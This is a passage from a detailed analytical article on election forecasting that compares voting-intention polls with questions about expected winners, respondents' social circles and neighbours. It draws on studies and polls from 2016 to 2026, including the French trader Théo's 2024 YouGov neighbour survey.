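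The correction is also the weak point, because Rothschild and Wolfers calculated the two offsets from the results of the same races they were forecasting. In a real forecast, the offset has to come from earlier elections, and partisans may be more optimistic in some years than in others. A sample can also be skewed in ways unrelated to party. Nobody knew in advance the offset for the 2020 Mechanical Turk respondents, most of whom didn't expect Biden to carry California. Rothschild and Wolfers also compared expectations with small, clustered samples of voting intentions, so their result doesn't show that the expectations of 1,000 Republicans would forecast better than a good intention poll of 1,000 voters.

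Most polls have a much milder version of the problem, in which one party's supporters answer slightly less often. Suppose a sample in a close race has 3 points too many Democrats. An intention poll will be wrong by 3 points. Democrats are about 42 points more likely than Republicans to expect a Democratic win, so the share expecting one will be about 1.3 points too high (0.42 × 3). On Rothschild and Wolfers's curve, that changes the forecast by only half a point.

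The real reduction was smaller. The ANES state samples overstated the Democratic vote by 3.1 points and the share expecting a Democratic win by 4.3 points, which corresponds to about 1.6 points of vote share on the curve. The winner question therefore halved the lean, whereas the calculation suggests it should have removed five-sixths. The calculation assumes that the Democrats and Republicans who answer a poll have the same expectations as those who don't, and the ANES figures suggest that this assumption was wrong.

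## Asking about friends and family

A respondent answering a winner question corrects for the way her friends lean, adds what she has read and names the candidate she expects to win. A social-circle question instead collects evidence behind that conclusion by asking what percentage of the people she knows will vote for each candidate.

Percentages show the size of the lead, which respondents can't convey by giving a single name. News should also affect their answers less, because published polls don't cover a respondent's own friends and family. Galesic and colleagues cite earlier research on characteristics such as health problems, in which the average of people's reports about their contacts was closer to the national figure than their guesses about the nation were. Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin, in *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends*, attribute errors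 in those guesses to the way people's judgments interact with their social surroundings.

But nobody corrects for the partisan lean of respondents' social circles any more. A Democrat with mostly Democratic friends reports mostly Democratic votes, and the pollster has to rely on Republicans' circles leaning just as far the other way.

### The 2016 and 2017 tests

Galesic and colleagues added the question to two American polls in the last days before the 2016 election. GfK's poll had 1,822 likely voters and USC's had 2,229 respondents. GfK and USC had recruited their panels mainly by drawing addresses at random, and lent devices to people without internet access. Every respondent answered both the intention question and the social-circle question.

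| Percent of the vote | Result | GfK, intentions | GfK, circles | USC, intentions | USC, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 48.2 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| Trump | 46.1 | 43.2 | 43.7 | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Others | 5.7 | 10.6 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| Average error | | 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Error in Clinton's lead | | +0.9 | +4.4 | −3.6 | −6.0 |

In both polls, the circle answers had the smaller average error, which is the result in the paper's title, but the larger error in Clinton's lead over Trump. Galesic and colleagues report both results and say that the better measure depends on how many prominent candidates there are and what the poll is for.

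The two measures give different results because of the minor candidates. In the GfK poll, the intention question overstated their share by 4.9 points and the social-circle question by 0.4. This difference accounts for nine-tenths of the social-circle question's improvement. In the USC poll, a similar improvement on minor candidates slightly outweighed larger errors on Clinton and Trump. In two-party shares, the intention question missed by 0.6 points in the GfK poll and 1.9 in the USC poll, while the social-circle question missed by 2.3 and 3.2. The 2016 national results are therefore evidence against the social-circle question for two-candidate races.

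The polls also leaned in opposite directions, GfK's towards Clinton and USC's towards Trump, and in each poll the answers about social circles leaned further the same way. If friends had made up for the voters each poll missed, those answers should have been closer to the result.

The circle answers did have less sampling error. The standard error of Clinton's share was 0.78 points for circles and 1.22 for intentions in the GfK poll, and 0.92 and 1.35 in the USC poll. By this measure, one circle answer was worth (1.22/0.78)², or 2.4, intention answers in the GfK poll and 2.2 in the USC poll. This gain is useful but small compared with the seven intention answers that a winner answer is worth in the informal-poll model.

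Reducing sampling error should help most in small samples, and these polls had only 27 respondents per state in the GfK poll and 44 in the USC poll. In the GfK poll, answers to the circle question indicated the right winner in 67 percent of states and voting intentions did so in 65 percent, a difference of about one state. In the USC poll, the circle question was right in 77 percent of states and intentions in 61 percent, a difference of about eight states. The ANES winner question did about as well as the USC circle question, at 81 percent, with samples of similar size but in different elections.

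Social-circle questions did particularly well in the 11 states that forecasters had marked as swing states before the vote. They picked the winner in nine of these states in the GfK poll and eight in the USC poll, compared with five and seven for questions about voters' own intentions and six for averages of state polls. Galesic and colleagues also single out five states that Trump won unexpectedly, where social-circle questions were right in four and the poll averages in none. The second comparison means little, since those states are on the list only because forecasters had expected Clinton to win them, and random guessing would have been right in two or three.

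The USC answers about social circles were the only one of the four sets of answers to give Trump a majority in the Electoral College. They also put him 4 points ahead in the popular vote, which he lost by 2, so an error in his favour probably helped them predict the right winner.

The USC poll interviewed the same 1,263 people in August, September, the last week of the campaign and after the election. Galesic and colleagues used these interviews to check whether people's social circles helped predict their own votes, and found that they helped slightly. Of two people who gave Trump the same chance of getting their vote, one whose circle was 20 points more favourable to him was about 3 points more likely to vote for him. Expectations about who would win added nothing to the prediction once intentions and circles were included. By September, these people's circles had turned towards Trump,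 while their own intentions still favoured Clinton. Friends may have persuaded some of them, and others may have described their own doubts as their friends' opinions. The two explanations can't be separated with these data.

The circle question seems to have done better in France. The polling firm BVA surveyed 1,003 people in the week before the first round of the 2017 presidential election, using quotas to match the population. Across the leading candidates, answers about circles were off by 1.2 points on average and answers about respondents' own intentions by 1.6. An average of 20 other polls was off by 0.8, so the circle question improved BVA's poll but didn't make it the best forecast available. BVA also asked the same people how they and their circles would vote in a possible second round between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, the two candidates who advanced. Macron won with 66.1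 percent. The circle question had put him at 64.2 percent, the intention question at 62.3, and an average of 18 polls from the week before that round at 60.8.

In France, questions about people's social circles were most useful for predicting turnout. Respondents' own answers implied that 89.6 percent would vote in the first round, while their reports about their circles implied 74.7 percent, close to the actual 75.8. The American circle answers were much less accurate. They implied turnout of 72.8 and 76.4 percent, when actual turnout was about 55. People who join American survey panels evidently either have friends who vote at high rates or overestimate how many of their friends vote.

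### Elections with many parties

Keeping track of how friends will vote should get harder as the number of parties grows. In *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties*, Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues (2022) asked respondents in two parliamentary elections for the percent chance that they would vote for each party and the percentage of their contacts who would.

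| | Netherlands 2017 | Sweden 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,230 | 1,963 |
| Time before the election | Five to six weeks | Two to four days |
| Parties listed | 13 | 8 |
| Average error, intentions | 1.45 | 2.20 |
| Average error, circles | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| Parties for which circles were closer | 9 | 6 |

Half of the circle question's total error in the Dutch election came from one party, Labour, which won 5.7 percent of the vote. Its estimated share was 10.2 percent from the intention question and 14.0 percent from the circle question. Without Labour, the average error would have been 0.7 points for the circle question and 1.2 for the intention question. Labour fell from 38 of the 150 seats to nine in that election. Respondents may have known how their friends voted last time but not that they had since changed their minds. If so, the circle question will tend to miss a party's collapse,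 at least when asked several weeks before the election.

There was little shyness to correct in the Netherlands or Sweden, where supporters of the populist Party for Freedom and Sweden Democrats might have hesitated to admit their choice. If embarrassment were a large source of error, voting intentions should have understated support for these parties, and answers about social circles should have corrected the error. Intentions slightly understated the Party for Freedom, at 12.4 percent against a result of 13.1, but overstated the Sweden Democrats, at 19.0 percent against 17.5. Answers about social circles were slightly closer for each party, but neither difference was statistically significant.

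The team tested the question again in Austria in 2024, in a survey of 990 people that came too late for a forecast to be published before the vote. Complexity Science Hub's *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025) reports that the average error across five parties and "other" was 1.9 points for the circle question and 3 for the intention question. The article lists eight elections in which the circle question did better, including the American one of 2024, for which it gives no figures. It also quotes Galesic as saying that questions about other people always did better than intentions within the same survey, which isn't true of Clinton's lead in 2016. USC Dornsife's *Can these questions continue to make political polls more accurate?* reports that in 2020 a forecast combining circle answers with answers about who would win each state mistakenly gave Trump a narrow Electoral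 College victory.

In both 2024 surveys, a third question, which asked people to estimate the percentage of all voters who would choose each candidate, did slightly better than the circle question. This counts somewhat against the argument that people should describe their friends because they know them better than the country, although the third question had not done better in the earlier American elections. The researchers who developed the circle question ran all eight tests, so results from other pollsters would be especially valuable.

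### When the leans cancel

The average of people's reports about their friends and family can be right even though nearly everyone's circle leans toward one candidate. Palermo and colleagues estimated that 24 percent of people's contacts in 2016 were on the other side. In a tied race with that share, Clinton voters would report that 76 percent of their contacts support Clinton and Trump voters would report 24 percent, which averages to 50.

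Palermo and colleagues worked out when this method fails. They treat the electorate as a network of voters joined by ties and divided into two camps. *M* is the true margin between the camps, and *q* is the share of ties that cross between them, so at *q* = 0 people know only voters in their own camp. For each combination of *M* and *q*, they generated 10,000 networks of 100,000 voters with an average of 50 contacts each, and polled 1,000 people in each network.

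The circle question had less sampling error than the intention question, but in the model the gain has a limit. If 24 percent of ties cross between camps (*q* = 0.24), the two camps' typical answers are 76 and 24, which are 52 points apart, while intentions count as 100 and 0. The variance of circle answers is therefore about 0.52², or 27 percent, of the variance of intentions, so a circle answer is worth at most 3.7 intention answers, however many friends each respondent has. The 2016 polls got only 2.4 and 2.2, presumably because real circles differ within a camp. If only a tenth of ties crossed, the limit would fall to 1.6.

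The circle question can also be biased. On average it gives a margin of approximately

*M*(1 − 2*q*²).

At *q* = 0.24, 2*q*² is 0.115, so a true 55–45 race appears as 54.4 to 45.6, and the lead shrinks from 10 points to 8.8. A tied race still appears tied. At *q* = 0.4, the 10-point lead would shrink to 6.8 points.

The formula rests on the assumption that members of both camps have, on average, the same number of ties inside their own camp. Each tie between the camps connects one member of each, so the smaller camp has more of these ties per person. Its members therefore have more contacts in total and appear in more people's circles, which makes their camp look bigger than it is. If voters in both camps had the same average number of contacts instead, the same derivation would give exactly *M* at any value of *q*. The bias comes from one camp having more contacts per person, not from like-minded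 friendships alone.

At *q* = 0.24, the bias is too small to matter in ordinary polls. In a 55–45 race it is 0.6 points of vote share, and under this model a random-sample poll of voting intentions would be more accurate than a circle poll only with more than about 5,000 respondents.

The model also implies that the question should reduce nonresponse bias. Suppose the race is tied but Clinton voters make up 53 percent of the sample. An intention poll gives her 53 percent. The circle poll gives 0.53 × 76 + 0.47 × 24, or 51.6 percent, which removes about half the error.

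In *On the Robustness of Social-Circle Surveys*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) got a similar result from simulated populations of 1,000, in which supporters and opponents of a policy had different chances of being sampled. The circle question halved the error in small samples even when each person knew the view of only one other. This follows from the set-up because respondents counted themselves as part of the circle and the simulation picked the other person at random. In further simulations, the question kept its advantage when people often ascribed their own opinion to their neighbours, and when they mixed almost entirely with people who agreed with them. But the basic set-up can't test what happens when one side is better connected, because everyone in it knows the same number of neighbours.

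### A correction that made things worse

A pollster who asks both questions can estimate *q*, because respondents report how many of their contacts are on the other side. Palermo and colleagues use that estimate to correct the circle figure. If *x* is the margin in respondents' own votes and *s* the margin in their circles, the corrected margin is

(*s* − *x*(1 − 2*q*)) / (2*q*(1 − *q*)).

The top line subtracts the part of the circle figure that reflects only who is in the sample. The remainder is evidence about people outside the sample, which the bottom line scales up to a full margin. In the simulations, this estimate beat an intention poll whenever voters averaged about ten or more contacts.

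It did not outperform any other method in 2016. Palermo and colleagues applied it to the GfK and USC polls after dropping supporters of minor candidates and counting each remaining respondent as a full vote for Clinton or Trump, so these leads differ from the ones above.

| Clinton's lead in points | GfK | USC |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents' own votes | 7.9 | −4.2 |
| Circles | 8.9 | −4.0 |
| Corrected | 13.2 | −5.0 |
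| Actual result | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Answers about respondents' own votes came closest to the election result in the GfK poll, while answers about their social circles came closest in the USC poll, by a very small margin. The corrected figure was the least accurate in both. Palermo and colleagues say, fairly, that two polls can't prove or disprove their framework, but the way it failed is still informative.

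Given the real result and the make-up of each sample, the model predicts that the GfK circles would show Clinton ahead by about 5 points and the USC circles would show her behind by about 1. Instead, the circles leaned about as far as the samples did. The correction treats any lean beyond the model's prediction as evidence about the electorate, and at these values of *q* it multiplies that excess by about 2.7.

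The most likely reason is that people who answer polls have friends who resemble them. A Trump voter willing to join GfK's panel may have known more Clinton voters than a Trump voter who threw the invitation away. The circle question then covers more people, but not the ones the poll is missing. Its smaller sampling error can also be misleading. In the GfK poll, the 95 percent range for Clinton's lead ran from 3.2 to 12.6 points based on respondents' own votes and from 5.6 to 12.2 points based on their circles. Both ranges exclude the true figure, and the narrower one is further from it.

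### More friends, or quieter ones

Suppose that in a tied race Clinton voters have 50 contacts each and Trump voters have 40. The camps are the same size, so their members have the same average number of contacts in the other camp, say 12. Clinton voters then report that 38 of their 50 contacts support Clinton, or 76 percent, and Trump voters report 12 of 40, or 30 percent. The average is 53 percent for Clinton, and interviewing more people doesn't remove the 3-point error. With more than roughly 220 respondents, a random-sample poll asking people how they themselves will vote would be more accurate.

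Dasgupta's social sampling can remove this kind of bias by weighting the friends each respondent reports. But, as *What Do Your Friends Think?* points out, respondents then need to know a lot about the network. For example, they need to know how many friends their friends have, which few people could say.

Asking about the whole country may make the problem worse. Palermo, Loreto and Cimini (2026), in *Beyond the Wisdom of the Crowd*, model people who form a view of the population from their friends' impressions, which in turn come from those friends' friends, and so on. In one example, two camps have 50 members each, but members of one have an average of ten ties within their camp and members of the other have five. The average person comes to believe that the less connected camp makes up about 37 percent of the population, compared with about 46 percent if people described only their direct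 contacts. This is a reason to prefer the circle question to the winner question, because impressions passed through many friends overstate the better-connected side more.

The same paper tests its model on surveys of 100 people each in Germany, the United States and South Korea, with questions such as what share of the country smokes. The model's predictions were closer to people's beliefs about their country than their reports about their social circles were, but both missed by more than sampling error could explain.

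How openly people discuss politics matters as much as how many friends they have. In the tied race above, where voters on both sides have equal numbers of friends and 24 percent of friendships cross between the sides, suppose one Trump voter in ten never mentions politics. If friends leave him out of their answers, Clinton gets 52 percent in the circle poll. If they assume he agrees with everyone else and count him for Clinton, she gets 55. Ahlstrom-Vij notes that one friend can know the other's vote without the reverse being true, so a dozen people may include a talkative voter in their answers even though he doesn't know how they will vote.

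The USC interviews give some reason to think people misjudge their circles. In August 2016, Trump voters said on average that about 68 percent of their contacts agreed with them, and Clinton voters said 71 percent. Just after the election, Trump voters said 77 percent and Clinton voters 68. The two groups in the sample were nearly the same size, and a friendship between a Clinton voter and a Trump voter belongs to both circles, so both groups should report about the same number of these friendships. Leaving aside minor candidates, accurate reports would mean that Trump voters went from having about 9 percent fewer contacts than Clinton voters to about 40 percent more in three months, and friendships don't change that fast. Some contacts who were undecided or backing minor candidates probably did move to Trump, and Galesic and colleagues suggest that Trump voters may also have projected their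 own choice onto their friends.

A warning might reduce projection. In an online experiment with 352 Americans, Ahlstrom-Vij told some of them that people tend to overestimate how many others share their politics, and asked them to bear this in mind. Their estimates of other people's support for Trump then depended less on their own support for him. They were estimating the views of strangers in a survey, so nobody yet knows whether the warning works when people estimate their friends' views.

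The answer depends on which friends the question covers. Before the 2024 election, the American poll *Voting Friendships and Family poll results* asked respondents whom various groups in their lives supported. Its results are percentages of respondents, not of votes.

| Group | Most support Harris | Most support Trump | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate family | 39 | 39 | 11 |
| Close friends | 38 | 33 | 13 |
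| Extended family | 30 | 34 | 16 |
| People at work | 20 | 22 | 16 |
| People from high school | 15 | 23 | 37 |

The same respondents' answers leaned towards Harris when they thought of their close friends and towards Trump, who narrowly won the popular vote, when they thought of old classmates. People seem surest about those closest to them, who are also the most alike. Half of respondents said almost all of their immediate family supported the same candidate. Galesic and colleagues define social contacts as everyone the respondent has been in touch with over the past month, which includes more varied people but requires more guessing.

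### Choosing whom to ask

Some people belong to many circles of friends, which produces what the sociologist Scott Feld called the friendship paradox, that your friends have, on average, more friends than you do. Imagine five people, one of whom is friends with the other four, who have no other friends. The average number of friends is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5, or 1.6. But four of the five have a friend with four friends, and the fifth has friends with one each, so the average person's friends have (4 × 4 + 1)/5, or 3.4.

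Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy use the paradox to decide whom a pollster should question. In one method, each randomly chosen person passes the circle question to a randomly chosen friend. In the other, the pollster follows a long chain from friend to friend and questions the person at the end. A program could follow such a chain on an online social network. Both methods tend to reach people with many contacts, whose answers cover more votes. They prove that when votes are unrelated to popularity, neither method has more error than asking randomly chosen people the circle question.

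But if one side has more friends, these methods make the bias worse. In the example with 50 and 40 contacts, the ordinary circle question gave Clinton 53 percent in a tied race. Passing the question to a random friend would give her about 54.4 percent, because the friend is more likely than not to be a Clinton voter. A long chain would give her 55.6 percent, which is her voters' share of all contacts (50 out of 90). A random intention poll would become more accurate than the chain method at about 65 respondents.

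Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy tested the methods on real networks, including Facebook friendships, scientists who had written papers together and politicians' Facebook pages, but they assigned the votes themselves. When votes had no connection with popularity, both methods beat an intention poll at every sample size tested. When votes were slightly connected with popularity, the methods reliably beat an intention poll only with fewer than about 50 respondents, which is roughly the size of the state samples in the 2016 polls and far smaller than an ordinary national poll.

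## Neighbour polls and the errors they are meant to fix

The neighbour question became famous after the 2024 election, when a French trader known as Théo won about $85 million by betting on Donald Trump and gave polls about neighbours much of the credit. The argument for such polls has three premises:

1. Some of a candidate's supporters are missing from intention polls, because they hide their choice or refuse to answer.
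2. Their neighbours know how they will vote.
3. The neighbours who do answer polls report this without slant.

If all three are true, the average neighbour answer should be closer to the result than the average voting intention. Neighbours also have a mathematical advantage over friends, because someone with many friends appears in many people's circles, while everyone lives in only one neighbourhood. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 voters live in an area where 70 percent support Harris, and the other 400 live in an area where 20 percent do. Harris has 420 + 80 votes, or 50 percent. If everyone reports accurately, 600 people answer 70 and 400 answer 20, and the average is also 50.

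Accurate reports about neighbours would also remove most of the nonresponse bias. In a tied race where 5.0 percent of Harris's supporters and 4.2 percent of Trump's answer polls, an intention poll would show Harris ahead 54–46. If half the voters live in areas that split 65–35 for Harris and half in areas that split 65–35 for Trump, 51.3 percent of respondents would come from the Harris areas. The average answer about neighbours would then be 0.513 × 65 + 0.487 × 35, or 50.4 percent for Harris, reducing the error from about 4 points to less than half a point.

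### Hiding a vote and refusing a poll

Some voters answer a poll but hide their choice by naming another candidate or saying they are undecided. Pollsters have to treat this problem differently from refusals, which leave voters out of the sample.

People who hide their vote may tell the truth if they have more privacy, for example on an online form with no interviewer. An indirect question might also work. Théo argued that people who won't reveal their own preference will reveal it indirectly when they guess their neighbours' votes, according to *How the Trump whale correctly called the election* (Osipovich, 2024) in the Wall Street Journal.

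Privacy doesn't help pollsters reach people who never pick up the phone. Guo and Fountain (2022), two NPR reporters who tried polling at Marist College, report in *Why pollsters are having a tough time surveying voters* that pollsters commonly dial 50 or 100 numbers to get one person's opinion. Marist also contacts people by text message and gives extra weight to those who are hard to reach, so one interview might count as 1.2.

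Another common remedy is to ask people how they voted last time and weight the sample to match the real result. But this works only if people report their past vote honestly. Suppose a sample has 50 Trump voters and 50 Harris voters, but five of the Trump voters say they voted for Harris. The pollster sees a 45–55 split and weights it to 50–50. The 45 who admit to voting for Trump then count as 50, and the five who don't count as about 4.5, so Trump voters make up 54.5 percent of the weighted sample. Nuttycombe and Foley, in *Total Recall Bias*, argue that this happened before the 2026 midterms, because some people who had soured on Trump no longer said they had voted for him. They estimate that this made a typical poll understate the Democrats by about 2 points, or by 1 point on more cautious assumptions.

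The neighbour question is meant to correct for both people who hide their vote and people who refuse polls, but these corrections need respondents to answer in opposite ways. A respondent can reveal a hidden vote without knowing anything about her neighbours, as long as she assumes they vote as she does. To make up for people who refuse polls, she has to set her own vote aside and report what the people around her will do. The more respondents project their own choice onto their neighbours, the better the question reveals hidden votes and the worse it measures the votes of people the poll missed.

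Gelman thinks the real problem in election polls is people refusing to respond. Galesic replied to his criticism in the comments on *Polling by asking people about their neighbors*, writing that nonresponse is also her team's main explanation for why the social-circle question works. In an interview with Complexity Science Hub, she gives two more reasons to ask about others: friends may sway undecided voters late in a campaign, and people may find it easier to say that others support an unpopular candidate.

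Researchers have long asked indirect questions about behaviour that people are ashamed of. The economist Peter Dorman told Gelman about a study of child labour for the International Labour Organization, in which he asked employers what they paid children and what they thought other employers paid. He had worried that employers would conceal the truth, but the two sets of answers were highly correlated. Agreement like that suggests few people are hiding anything, but disagreement is harder to interpret because respondents may be wrong about other people.

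### Théo's survey

Joe Nocera told the story of the bet in The Free Press, and Packer (2024) reprinted it in *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump's Win*. In mid-October 2024, Théo asked YouGov to study "shy voter effects" in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin and to deliver the results within a week. YouGov added North Carolina. Théo had read about Galesic and colleagues' social-circle polls, but he asked for a question about neighbours instead. Ashley Grosse, who runs YouGov's scientific research unit, found the idea interesting but doubted it would turn up anything useful.

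| State | Own vote | Neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Harris 49–46 | Trump 52–37 | Trump by 1.4 |
| Pennsylvania | Harris 49–47 | Trump 52–37 | Trump by 1.7 |
| Wisconsin | Trump 48–47 | Trump 52–36 | Trump by 0.9 |

The lead based on people's own voting intentions was off by 4.4 points in Michigan, 3.7 in Pennsylvania and 0.1 in Wisconsin. The lead based on their answers about neighbours was off by 13 to 15 points in each state. Those answers also leave 11 or 12 percent for other candidates, who got 2 percent or less. Either respondents were careless with their percentages, or Nocera's figures are the share of people who thought each candidate was ahead in their area, rather than the average of the vote shares they gave.

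Théo told Nocera that these answers matched the betting odds, which gave Trump a 55 to 60 percent chance in each of the three states. But he was comparing a vote share with a chance of winning. Leaving out other candidates, 52–37 gives Trump about 58 percent of the vote. A candidate who really has that share is almost certain to win, while one with a 58 percent chance of winning is barely ahead.

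He then reasoned that if Trump had a 60 percent chance in each state, Harris had at best a 10 percent chance of winning all three, which she needed to do. If the three results were independent, her chance would have been 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent. But the states tend to vote the same way, as Trump won all three in 2016, lost all three in 2020 and won all three again in 2024. If they always voted the same way, Harris's chance would have been 40 percent. On Théo's own numbers, then, Trump's chance was between 60 and 94 percent, and probably well below the 90 percent he settled on.

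Théo had already bet $30 million on Trump before he hired YouGov, partly because Trump had done better than his swing-state polls in 2020. After seeing the neighbour answers, he raised the stake to $80 million. He did not take the answers literally, though. He predicted that Trump would get 49 or 50 percent of the national vote and win six of the seven battleground states. Trump got just under 50 percent and won all seven. Gelman, writing before YouGov published any figures, guessed that Théo was lucky to have picked a year when neighbour polls pointed the right way, but gave him credit for judging how to use them.

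### Four right answers from a biased question

In a later analysis for YouGov, Alexis Essa and Brad Jones checked the neighbour answers against the vote. They used interviews with likely voters from 24 October to 4 November, 1,000 each in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and 600 in North Carolina. (Nocera gives about 1,200 per state, so his figures may come from a slightly different set of interviews.) Essa and Jones estimated the vote in each respondent's ZIP code area from precinct returns and compared it with the respondent's answer about the neighbourhood.

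The neighbour answers were highly correlated with the real vote. People generally knew whether they lived in a Democratic or a Republican area. But as state forecasts, the answers heavily overstated Trump's vote. They predicted the right winner in all four states, but the result fell outside their 95 percent range each time. The intention question predicted the right winner only in North Carolina and Wisconsin, but the result fell inside its range in every state.

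A biased question can easily pick the right winner in a close race. Suppose a question adds 5 points to Trump's share in every state. It will show him ahead wherever he gets more than 45 percent of the two-party vote, which includes every close state. It is therefore right only in the close states he wins, which is no better than guessing Trump every time. The same four states were also close in 2020, but Biden won Michigan by 2.8 points, Pennsylvania by 1.2 and Wisconsin by 0.6, so a neighbour question with the same lean would have been right only in North Carolina.

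The intention question pointed to the wrong winner in two of the four states, about as many as sampling error alone would produce. Trump won 50.7 percent of the two-party vote in Michigan, and the standard error of a poll of 1,000 people is 1.6 points, so even a random sample would show him behind about a third of the time. Across the four states, unbiased polls of these sizes would show the right winner ahead in 2.8 states on average.

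Essa and Jones also found that Harris supporters thought their areas were more Democratic than they were, except in the most Democratic places, and Trump supporters thought theirs were more Republican. Equal errors would cancel in an evenly divided sample, but Trump supporters were further off, especially those living in Democratic areas, which probably explains the lean. If Trump supporters overstated his local share by 20 points and Harris supporters overstated hers by 4, the average estimate of Trump's share would be (20 − 4)/2 = 8 points too high. That is about the size of the miss in Michigan, if Nocera's figures are average percentages.

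These findings count against the hidden-voter explanation. If many people who claimed to support Harris were secretly for Trump and revealed it when describing their neighbours, self-described Harris supporters should have made their areas sound more Republican than they were. Mostly they made them sound less Republican. The intention figures also suggest there were few hidden voters. Trump had 48.4 percent of the two-party vote among Michigan respondents and got 50.7 percent in the election. One Trump voter in 22 telling YouGov that he was voting for Harris would explain the whole gap, but so would ordinary sampling error. Taking the neighbour answers at face value would mean that about one Trump voter in six was hiding his choice.

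Essa and Jones allow that respondents' pessimism about Harris might have reflected a real sense that she was going to lose. They say that only repeating the question in other elections could settle this. Other pollsters, including Fox News in 2020 and Marist in 2022, had already asked similar questions.

### Fox News in 2020

In August 2020, Fox News (2020) asked 1,000 registered voters by phone whom their neighbours were supporting. Trump came out ahead, 39 to 34 percent, although the same people preferred Biden by 49 to 42. *More voters think neighbors backing Trump over Biden* (Barrabi, 2020) reported that Trump's lead on the neighbour question had grown to 49 to 38 in early October. Biden then led 53 to 43 among likely voters, and he won the national vote by 4.5 points.

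Intention polls had overstated Biden's lead, so the neighbour answers differed from them in the right direction but overshot by more than 15 points in October. The USC poll's experimental questions wrongly gave Trump the Electoral College that year. They also pointed to a closer popular vote than most polls did, according to Key's *Are these experimental polling questions pointing to a Trump victory*. A reader of Gelman's blog noted that a trader who relied on the Fox News answers in 2020 would have lost heavily.

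The change between the two polls is stronger evidence against the neighbour question than its error in either one. From August to October, Biden's lead in respondents' own voting intentions grew from 7 points to 10, while Trump's lead in their guesses about their neighbours grew from 5 to 11. The August voting-intention figures cover all registered voters and the October ones cover likely voters, so they aren't perfectly comparable. Respondents also became more willing to guess how their neighbours would vote. The share naming neither candidate fell from 27 to 13 percent, and 10 of those 14 points went to Trump.

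Daron Shaw, who helps run the Fox News poll, considered the hidden-voter explanation at the time but preferred a simpler one, that Biden supporters were more likely to think they had Trump voters living next door. The results by party fit this explanation. In August, 67 percent of Republicans thought their neighbours would back Trump, while 56 percent of Democrats thought theirs would back Biden. In the October poll, according to Fox News, 22 percent of Democrats said their neighbours were for Trump and 9 percent of Republicans said theirs were for Biden.

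Some of those Democrats were probably right. The Fox News question took one name per respondent, so a candidate could lead on it without leading the overall vote, just by being ahead in the areas where most voters live. Suppose 40 percent of voters live in areas that split 65–35 for the Democrat and 60 percent live in areas that split 60–40 for the Republican. The Democrat gets 26 + 24 = 50 percent of the vote, a tie. But if everyone accurately names the local leader, the Republican leads 60 to 40 on the neighbour question. Democratic voters do cluster in cities, but less neatly than in this example, so the effect probably explains only part of Trump's lead. YouGov avoided the problem in 2024 by asking for percentages. Grosse guesses that Democrats in Michigan often live in mixed neighbourhoods and know it. That could explain why they report many Trump voters nearby, but not why the average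 of those reports was too high.

### Marist in 2022

For the 2022 midterms, Guo and Fountain persuaded Marist to add a question about who would win and another about how respondents' friends, family and coworkers would vote. They hoped that talking to one person would become like talking to a dozen. Livingston (2022) reports in *Poll Problems* that, among registered voters, Republicans led by 12 points on the friends question and 10 on the winner question. Among those who would definitely vote, the leads were 16 and 14 points.

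Marist Poll (2022) published tables of ordinary voting intentions for 24–27 October, probably from the same poll. The parties were tied at 46 percent among 1,469 registered voters, and the Republicans led 49–46 among the 1,200 who were definitely voting. The Republicans won the national House vote by about 3 points, so the ordinary question was almost exactly right among definite voters, and there was no hidden Republican vote for a question about friends to detect.

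In *How did NPR's poll get things so so so wrong* (2022), Gelman points out that nobody at the time thought the Republicans would win by 12 or 16 points, yet NPR reported the figures without comment. The complaint is fair, but the gap may not be a forecast of the vote. If each respondent had to name a single party, 16 points is the difference between the share of respondents whose circles seemed Republican and the share whose circles seemed Democratic. This way of counting can make a modest lead in votes look much larger, as it does with the winner question. Gelman never found the exact wording of the question, but one of his readers listened to the podcast and heard the hosts paraphrase it in several ways, sometimes as being about "social contacts".

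The 2026 midterms would have been a useful test because the Democrats won the House vote comfortably, but neighbour questions don't seem to have been prominent in that campaign. In the last full week of October, The Economist/YouGov asked people who would control the House and the Senate, as well as how they intended to vote. YouGov's *National Pre-election Study* (2026), with 3,915 likely voters, put the Democrats ahead 53–44 on voting intention, very close to the exit poll's 54–44. A neighbour question that leaned as far towards the Republicans as the ones in 2024 would have shown them ahead.

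### Why the answers lean Republican

Gelman suggests two reasons for the 2022 result. Republicans may have been more open about their politics, so respondents overestimated how many they knew. Republicans may also have larger families and groups of friends, so more respondents would count them. This network bias affects any question about contacts. Openness can also explain a Republican lean in answers about neighbourhoods, but larger groups of friends can't, since each voter lives in only one neighbourhood.

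Livingston makes a similar point about openness, using the idea of pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that they are in the minority. If Republicans make most of the noise and Democrats keep quiet, even Democrats will come to think that most people around them vote Republican. This reverses the hidden-voter argument, because the hidden voters in 2022 were Democrats, who hid their views from their neighbours rather than from pollsters. The original argument also has a weakness, because someone who won't tell an anonymous pollster that he supports Trump probably hasn't told his neighbours either, so their answers can't correct for his silence.

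Older research suggests that the lean doesn't depend on Trump or on recent campaigns. Carroll Glynn's *Perceptions of others' opinions as a component of public opinion* (1989), quoted by Gelman, found that people tend to see their neighbours as more conservative than themselves. James Fields and Howard Schuman's *Public Beliefs About the Beliefs of the Public* (1976), based on three surveys in the Detroit area, found that people assumed others shared their opinions and also thought the public was more conservative on racial issues than it was. If people have guessed this way for half a century, a neighbour question should favour Republicans in most American elections, including those that Democrats win. The social-circle question hasn't leaned so consistently, perhaps because people know their friends' politics better and have to guess less. In 2016 it overstated Clinton's lead in one poll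 and Trump's position in the other.

### Adjusting the answers

Gelman still thinks such questions could be useful with the right adjustments. After the 2022 failure he proposed breaking down the answers about friends by respondents' age, ethnic group, education, state, party, and urban or rural residence, to find out who was reporting so many Republican friends. In 2024 he recommended poststratification, the usual weighting of such groups to match the population, but said he wasn't sure how to adapt it to answers about other people.

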